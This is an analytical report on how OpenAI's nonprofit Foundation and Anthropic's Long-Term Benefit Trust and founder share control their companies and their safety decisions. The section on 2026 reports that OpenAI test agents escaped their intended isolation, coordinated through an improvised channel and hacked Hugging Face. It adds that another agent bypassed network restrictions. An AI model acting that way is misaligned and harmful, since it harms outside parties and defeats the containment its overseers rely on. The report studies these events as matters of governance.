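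The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI kept the full report private, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached these conclusions.

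The summary and Toner's account conflict less than they seem to. No single dangerous product appears to have prompted the vote. But a board cannot supervise safety without reliable information from the chief executive, because part-time directors have few other sources.

### Why the dismissal failed

The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody could legally overrule them. They could have kept Shear and accepted the resignations. Toner reportedly told colleagues that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission.

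That argument was weak because OpenAI's collapse would not have ended the work. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology, supplied its computing power and had offered to hire its staff. If the directors had held out, mostly the same people might have built similar models at Microsoft, which owed its duties to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have kept control of very little.

The directors also made their position worse by not preparing staff or Microsoft for the decision, having no permanent successor ready and refusing to give reasons even when employees demanded them. A board that had published its evidence and agreed on a successor might have kept more of its staff, so this failure does not prove that a nonprofit board can never dismiss a popular chief executive.

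The departing directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to it, and Altman accepted an outside review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the review ended.

Altman had no votes at OpenAI, unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, but he still ended up with a new board because the employees and Microsoft would not work with the old one. Changes to voting rights would not have prevented the board's replacement.

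### How the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

OpenAI's managers had considered ending the nonprofit's control well before the crisis. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft whose stated aims included removing the nonprofit "from formal control", according to the ruling published by FindLaw. In late 2024 OpenAI publicly proposed a version of this, in which the business would become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit no longer oversaw.

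Two state attorneys general had authority over OpenAI as a charity, because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. In April 2025, nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's lawyers said in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition rested on serious misconceptions. By then OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this change of plan to prompting from Jennings and Bonta.

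The attorneys general let the reorganisation proceed in October 2025 in return for commitments from OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said these commitments would protect the charity's assets and ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety. Investors could not have secured them because they had no vote in the nonprofit.

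### The Foundation's shares and their limits

The business is now OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and holds a warrant for significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock called Class N. According to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone can appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation holds this stock.

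The Foundation would still appoint the whole board even if it sold its entire 26% stake or OpenAI issued new shares. A founder with supervoting shares, by contrast, loses control by selling too many of them.

The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its governance guidelines or its mission;
- sell the business or its main assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors; or
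- amend its charter in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

Both attorneys general call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them, so investors may also have a removal right. If they do, they could dismiss a director who held back a profitable model, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation's right to approve new voting shares also has an exception for Class B stock. The company may authorise more of it, or issue it in an acquisition, without that approval. This exception would serve little purpose if Class B shares carried no vote relating to directors. Only the Foundation appoints directors, so that vote may concern their removal, but the memorandum does not describe it.

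The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. It would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to a charter change that removed its power to appoint directors, but the memorandum does not forbid the change. Investors preparing for a stock market listing might well ask for this change. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027. If it listed with the Class N rights intact, it would probably count as a controlled company and could claim exemptions from some independence rules. The memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors, but the company's board decides who is independent.

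### The committee that can stop a release

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation with a stricter rule that directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. On pricing, hiring and other business decisions, directors can also weigh profit. The old operating agreement put the mission first in all decisions, so the reorganisation narrowed that protection.

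The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to enforce the rule. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman among its members, which meant that the chief executive helped to judge his own company's releases. He left it that September, when the board gave the committee its present authority. Under the memorandum:

- The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
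- It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security in developing and releasing models.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. At the trial of Musk's suit in May 2026, he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, calls it encouraging but notes that nobody has disclosed which models were involved or the reasons for the delays.

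The testimony establishes that the committee uses its power. It cannot show what happens when management objects, since Kolter said management had not.

The contract that gives the committee its approval right is also secret. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether "safety and security" covers only the decision to release a model or also how OpenAI trains and tests models internally, a question that became urgent in July 2026.

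### Who made the decisions of 2026

On the weekend of July 11, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they shared messages and files through an improvised channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, employees saw warning signs as early as May, when a team noticed agents from separate tests communicating with each other. On June 27 OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company realised that its agents were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

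These decisions concerned safety and security, so the company's directors had to consider only the mission if the decisions reached them. But the record does not show that anyone told the directors or the committee about the warnings before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

In August OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and would keep its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run ten days later and began releasing Astra on September 3.

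Another agent then got around network restrictions during training on September 20, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI responded with a broader pause on tool use by its most capable models. On September 28 Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

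| Decision | Who took it, on the public record | Safety committee's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays to models, by May 2026 | The committee requested them | Formal request |
| Continuing the hacking tests, June and July | OpenAI staff | None known |
| Training pauses, August | OpenAI, with no decision-maker named | None known |
| Restarting the largest run, August 28 | OpenAI, with no decision-maker named | None known |
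| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | OpenAI, with no decision-maker named | Had the power to stop it and did not |
| Wider pause, late September | OpenAI, with no decision-maker named | None known |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, according to press reports | None known |

The public record does not show whether the board, the committee or management decided on the pauses and on shelving the model. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by September 11, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

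Shelving a flagship model shortly before a possible listing is weak evidence of nonprofit control. It is expensive, so defenders of the structure can cite it as the mission taking priority. But two months after a criminal complaint over the previous incident, a company with ordinary shareholders might also hold back a model that went beyond its limits, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. A release that management wanted and the committee blocked would be stronger evidence.

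The committee may also lack clear standards to apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI classed Astra as critical in hacking without updating the framework. OpenAI had promised an update on August 18, after the incident.

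### Nine directors on both boards

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticized the first restructuring plan, makes the main argument for a nonprofit controller. Control by a charity lets OpenAI take the investment it needs without letting commercial pressure decide what it builds. A founder with supervoting shares can change his mind about safety or leave his votes to his children, but the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission, and a public official can sue them for breaching it.

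The argument assumes that the Foundation's directors can judge the company independently. The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. To replace the company's directors, the other two would need votes from four of those nine, who might have to remove themselves or their colleagues.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models weakens the claim that the nonprofit never intervenes, but he is one of the two directors who do not sit on both boards.

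A practical argument for overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early. A wholly separate Foundation board could end up like Boeing's directors, who knew too little about safety because managers chose what to tell them. Directors on both boards could use their knowledge for the mission, if they were willing to act against a business they also help to run.

Several directors have other reasons to protect the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure, points out that Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners commercially with OpenAI. D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in companies that do business with OpenAI. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez of the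 digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, run companies that are OpenAI customers. None of these ties proves that a director put money before safety, but each gives a director more to lose if OpenAI slows down.

The Foundation has a financial interest too. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion in September 2026, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. By comparison, it planned to give away at least $1 billion over a year. Directors can sincerely believe that a richer Foundation will do more good, which gives them a charitable reason to favour growth. The company's directors and the committee must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions, partly to exclude this kind of reasoning.

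The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the Foundation any staff it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement, so if the committee lacks help, the board could fix that itself. Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description is surprisingly narrow, since the Foundation's committee can halt a release.

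The newest director is less clearly an insider. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. The Foundation says he will join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

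When he joined, Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. A director who has said this publicly is unlikely to approve releases out of habit. But D'Angelo and two other directors of the company also sat on the committee after Altman left it in 2024. If all three remain, Christiano and Kolter are a minority even on the committee.

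### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general remain the main outside check on the Foundation's directors. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the Foundation's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies as "all of humanity". She is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's rights are more detailed. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, weaker Class N rights, or the move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

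The memorandum gives Attorney General Bonta 21 days' notice of a change but no power to veto it. If he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the change or go to court, and 21 days leaves little time to prepare a case. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no penalty for a breach. It reserves all the attorney general's other rights, including the general power to sue over misuse of charitable assets.

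Under these terms, neither attorney general can appoint a director or order OpenAI to withhold a model. They can demand information, threaten a lawsuit and make a dispute public before a stock market listing, when OpenAI would least want the publicity. Their influence in 2025 came largely from OpenAI's need to complete the reorganisation. Now that the reorganisation is complete, they have less to bargain with, at least until the listing.

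California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The investigation could establish what the safety committee knew, which OpenAI has not made public.

### Who else may enforce the mission

Musk's suit tested whether anyone besides a public official can sue over OpenAI's purpose. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court, alleging that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that the defendants had broken its terms by turning OpenAI into a commercial business.

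Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the reorganisation while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she wrote that whether a trust existed was "a toss-up". Fortune (2025) reported that she would have been inclined to stop OpenAI from leaving the nonprofit's control if a trust had clearly existed.

OpenAI (2025) then asked her to dismiss the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to bring it and that no trust existed. She refused on January 15, 2026. Her reasoning on who may sue has several steps:

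- In 1964 the California Supreme Court held in *Holt* that the attorney general is not the only one who can enforce a charitable trust. Others with a "special interest" in it, such as its trustees, may sue as well.
- In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue a university foundation over the conditions attached to a gift.
- The current *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that California courts often follow, says that whoever creates a charitable trust may enforce it. The previous edition said the opposite.
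- Musk could therefore sue both as the trust's alleged creator and because he had a special interest in its purpose.

OpenAI objected that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, which legally own what a donor puts into them. The judge replied that the funds had passed on his gifts as he advised, and that barring such donors from suing would leave many charitable trusts hard to enforce. She also applied California's law on standing, even though OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, because its assets and main activities are in California.

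The ruling helps donors who attached specific terms to a gift. Musk said he gave on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and the judge left for trial whether he had imposed those terms. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust of this kind. The ruling does not help users, neighbours or others whom an unsafe model might harm, since *Holt* was partly meant to protect charities from suits by the general public. It is also a federal trial judge's reading of California law, so it does not bind state courts in California or Delaware.

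Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late. An advisory jury reached that finding on May 18, 2026, after about 90 minutes, and the judge adopted it, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Musk had asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo the reorganisation. The cut-off dates for suing ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that he had known enough to sue by 2021.

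The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, a point Musk stressed when he announced an appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk owns a rival company. The donors with the best legal claim to enforce OpenAI's purpose gave their money before 2019, while it was still purely a nonprofit. Time limits may now bar them from challenging decisions made then, though perhaps not later breaches.

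## Anthropic's trust and founder share

Two bodies elect Anthropic's board, and neither needs votes from public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders elect the other three through Founder LLC, which holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board.

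Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), or $81.3 billion in total. The seven co-founders sold 23.6 million of those shares, worth about $280 million each, and the company sold the rest.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of stock:

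| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
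| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor. This rule is unlikely to keep anyone from leaving, because the shares have no financial value.

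The founders of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX get their extra votes from shares that also entitle them to part of the company's profits. At Anthropic, however, the trust and Founder LLC can each keep their power without owning any of the business.

### Why public shareholders cannot win a vote

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that worked from the final prospectus, explains that Anthropic calculates the share's weight afresh for each vote. If the Class A shares carry *V* votes, the founder share carries *F*, where

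*F* / (*F* + *V*) = 0.501, which gives *F* = (0.501 / 0.499)*V* ≈ 1.004*V*.

The founder share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. Anthropic had roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares after the offering, so the founder share carried about 7.53 billion votes. If the company doubled the number of Class A shares, the founder share's votes would double too. At Meta, by contrast, each new share issue dilutes Zuckerberg's voting power a little.

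The margin is wider at normal turnout. If holders of 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founder share would have 55.7% of the votes cast.

The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven has about 1.6% of the company's total votes through these shares. If the founders all vote the same way, they have

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%.

Outside investors hold 38.7% of the vote, so that is the most support a shareholder proposal could get at full turnout if every founder opposed it. Readers of Anthropic's future voting results will need to adjust them for the founders' votes, as they do with Meta's.

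The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company. The other six founders hold similar amounts, for a combined stake of about 14%. That is close to Zuckerberg's position at Meta, except that seven people share the voting power.

The gap between votes and ownership is likely to grow. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would leave them with about 3% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Founders with little to gain from a higher share price may find it easier to turn down profit for safety. They would also bear little of the financial loss from a bad decision.

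### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides, although some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four people can therefore control the outcome. If the other three founders sided with every outside shareholder, together they would have 43.5% of the votes and still lose.

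When the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum. For example, if one founder abstains and the others split three to three over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes oppose, 60% of the Class F votes would also go against it, and it would fail. The decision therefore passes to the Class A shareholders, including the founders, who own about 22% of those shares. The seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, so this rule will matter more once one of them leaves.

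A founder can lose membership in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times about a September draft of the prospectus. Dismissal without cause is not one of the grounds, so if the board dismissed Dario Amodei over an honest disagreement about safety, he might keep his vote in Founder LLC and, with three colleagues' support, his seat on the board.

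As founders leave, control of the Class F share becomes more concentrated. It takes three of five members to direct the share, but only two if membership falls to three, and those two could be the Amodei siblings. The share starts to expire only after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes it back without payment 450 days later. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

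The founder share does not expire after a set number of years. The September draft counted founders' successors toward the minimum of three, which could keep the share in effect after the founders are gone.

Once the Class F share ends, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Class A shareholders would then fill the three seats outside the trust's control. If each of those seats fell in a different group, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors. Meta's charter has a similar provision, but at Anthropic public shareholders would still not control the board, because the trust would keep its four seats.

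### Why Anthropic added the founder share

Anthropic added the founder share in an amendment to its first draft prospectus, according to a deal lawyer who compared the company's seven drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Under the first draft, the trust would still have elected most of the board, but Class A shareholders, including the founders as a large minority, would have decided everything else. Buyers at the listing therefore got weaker rights than Anthropic had first planned to offer, although Anthropic disclosed this on the cover of the prospectus.

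Anthropic explains the arrangement by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that the arrangement could lead to decisions against their financial interests. It said it had already given up profit by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and by using its computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators.

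Those examples support the founder share less than they appear to, because Anthropic made both choices without it. They show, though, that the founders have sometimes accepted a commercial cost. Anthropic could argue that such choices will be harder for a listed company, whose investors can compare its results with competitors' every quarter.

The trust's majority on the board already protects decisions about models from a shareholder vote. The founder share adds control over matters that go to shareholders, such as mergers and charter changes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report, notes Anthropic's warning that the structure could impede an unwanted merger or an attempt to remove directors. The founder share would also limit the trust as well as the public, because the founders could vote down a merger that the trust's directors had approved.

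SOC Investment Group, which works with union-affiliated pension funds, asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale, and then published a letter on November 10 urging caution about the listing. The offering went ahead nine days later and was reportedly almost seven times oversubscribed. As at SpaceX, far more investors were willing to accept the terms than tried to change them.

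Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, listing made it easier for shareholders to sue its directors over how they balance profit against the public interest. Shareholders now need a $2 million stake to sue, which is only about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Any pension fund can afford that, although such a suit would still be hard to win.

### How the trust could stop a release

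The trust does not run Anthropic. It influences the company by choosing directors and advising its leaders.

| Decision | Who can decide it |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove the four Class T directors | The trust |
| Elect the other three directors | Founder LLC |
| Pass or defeat an ordinary shareholder proposal | Founder LLC |
| Amend the charter | The board proposes, then shareholders vote |
| Withhold a model or dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board |

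If Anthropic's managers planned to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could not order them to stop. They could ask their four directors, who could outvote the other three, to vote against the release. If the four refused, the trust could remove them and elect replacements willing to do so.

The trust could use the same route to dismiss Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in late 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The trust cannot do so directly, but the directors it elects can. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk.

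The trustees would first have to learn about the release. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the design, describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. A model release that management approves without a board vote might not trigger that right. The trustees would then depend on their directors to tell them, and those directors depend on management for information, as Boeing's directors did.

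Under Delaware's default rule on written consent, the trust could replace its directors by signing a document, without a shareholder meeting, and Founder LLC could do the same for the other three seats. If a charter forbids written consent, they have to wait for an annual or special meeting. These rules make little difference to public shareholders, who could at most put a question to a vote that the founders would win.

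The founders cannot abolish the trust's seats by themselves through a charter amendment. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust's directors are a majority of the board. Those directors could refuse to propose an amendment that weakened the trust.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust controls. Drug companies have long tested products before release, but neither director is an AI researcher. An AI researcher chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a release on its own. Anthropic's committee is not publicly known to have that power, so it would probably have to win a vote of the full board to stop a release.

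Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is Anthropic's lead independent director and holds one of the board seats the trust fills. He had stock awards worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Hastings would not personally profit from the fund's investment. Even so, these interests partly bring back the pressure the trust was supposed to reduce.

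Because Anthropic is a controlled company, it can also put an executive on the committee that nominates directors, and it chose Daniela Amodei. Her seat does not affect the trust's right to choose four directors.

### Who chooses the trustees

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Anthropic selected the original five. Under the 2023 design, trustees served one-year terms, so they could drop a colleague by not re-electing them. Shareholders have no vote in these decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's board also chooses its own successors, and both bodies could gradually fill with people who agree with one another or with the company.

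The trustees' backgrounds have changed. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. The chair is now Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. The other trustees include Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. In October 2026 the trustees added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

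These are eminent people with reputations to protect, which should make them harder to pressure. But none made a career in AI safety research, so they may depend more on Anthropic's staff to judge technical risks.

Enforcing the trustees' duties is difficult too. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal instead of named people. The 2023 agreement let the company enforce it, along with groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Investors, whose influence the trust exists to limit, are therefore the people best placed to take the trustees to court. A charity controls OpenAI, so two state attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf.

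Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, while the contract that gives OpenAI's safety committee its approval right remains secret.

### From one seat to four

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to change directors' incentives. The company argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that shareholders' exclusive rights to elect, remove and sue directors push a board toward financial goals, even when its legal duties allow it to pursue others. The trust changed who elects and removes most directors, but shareholders kept the exclusive right to sue them.

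The number of directors the trust could elect grew in stages from one of five to two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The charter set the last stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

The trust was slow to use these rights. It could elect one director in 2023, but its first announced choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, did not join the board until May 2024. Hastings followed a year later. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* cited a figure of $13.7 billion raised by November 2024, more than twice the $6 billion threshold. If the board had confirmed that month that Anthropic had passed the threshold, the trust would have had the right to a majority by July 2025. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors were a majority until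 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined.

The delay did not necessarily break any rule, since the trustees could take their time choosing a candidate. The eight months began with a decision by the board, so the directors who stood to lose their majority had some control over when the trust would gain one.

### The old shareholder override

Until the listing, large supermajorities of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, reasoning that the trust was an experiment and might need correction. The required majorities rose as the trust gained power.

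*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog that monitors AI companies, publishes charter text that set out two routes to approval. One required approval from several groups, including holders of half the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of the general votes. Both excluded non-voting preferred shares, and the second also excluded any votes belonging to the trust.

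Critics saw the failsafe as a serious weakness because investors who disliked a cautious board could have removed the trust's power to elect it. But those investors would have needed nearly all the voting shareholders to agree, and the founders owned enough stock to make that hard without their support.

The first route could not continue in its old form after the listing, because none of Anthropic's five current share classes is preferred stock. The second could have continued in a revised form. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for changing the Class T arrangements, but does not describe those conditions.

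If those conditions still include an 85% vote of all shareholders, the founder share means that outside investors could no longer meet them without the founders' consent, even though the clause was written to let investors correct the trust. Outside investors hold 38.7% of the votes. The founders hold 61.3%, so they would need another 23.7 points, or about three-fifths of the outside vote. This would protect the trust from investors acting alone, but not if founders and investors both wanted more freedom to release models.

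### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a member of Founder LLC, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The argument has some force, because if one careful company stops, less careful ones may take its place at the frontier. But a commitment to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and competitors were also racing ahead when Anthropic made this one.

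Under the policy's own rules, the chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer proposed changes to it, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted but no veto.

Their directors were in a stronger position. Six people sat on the board that month: the Amodei siblings; Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital; and Kreps, Hastings and Liddell, whose seats belonged to the trust. Because a tied vote does not pass a motion, the trust's three directors could have blocked the new policy by voting together against it.

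The trustees do not appear to have commented publicly on the decision. They may have agreed that the old pledge would do more harm than good, or had doubts and decided not to press them. Neither the board nor the trust has published a record showing which. The safety committee in its current form had no role, because Narasimhan had not yet joined the board and Liddell had been a director for less than two weeks.

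This is the clearest known case in which the trust's purpose and Anthropic's commercial interest may have conflicted, and there is no public sign that the trust slowed the company down. That doesn't prove the trust is powerless, and since April 2026 its directors have been able to win a board vote without any founder's support, which they could not do in February. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the structure if the trustees had explained what advice they gave.

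### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of guardians

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, warns that people appointed to protect a company's mission may use their power too freely. According to Fortune's report on the paper (2026), only three for-profit companies have ever installed mission guardians who can override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune says the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's ended in spectacular failure and the one at OpenAI has already had one meltdown.

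Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would protect the ice cream maker's social mission. The arrangement broke down after Ben & Jerry's said in 2021 that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several US states pulled pension money out of Unilever, which sold the Israeli business to a local licensee. The independent board sued Unilever. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism.

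The comparison is right that guardians with no money in a company can impose large losses on its owners, who then have good reason to fight back. At Ben & Jerry's, investors suffered and so did the mission, since the products stayed on sale and the chief executive lost his job. OpenAI's directors also lost their fight, but to staff and Microsoft rather than to a shareholder vote.

Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic differs from the other two. Ben & Jerry's independent board had authority over the brand's social mission, but Unilever owned the business and controlled its money, so the two were bound to come into conflict. At Anthropic, one board decides both safety and commercial questions, and its directors must consider shareholders' interests as well as the public's. The trustees only choose directors, so they cannot overrule a decision themselves.

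Anthropic relied on that difference after OpenAI's crisis. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. Her view is more accurate, since the trust's four directors can now dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, as OpenAI's directors did.

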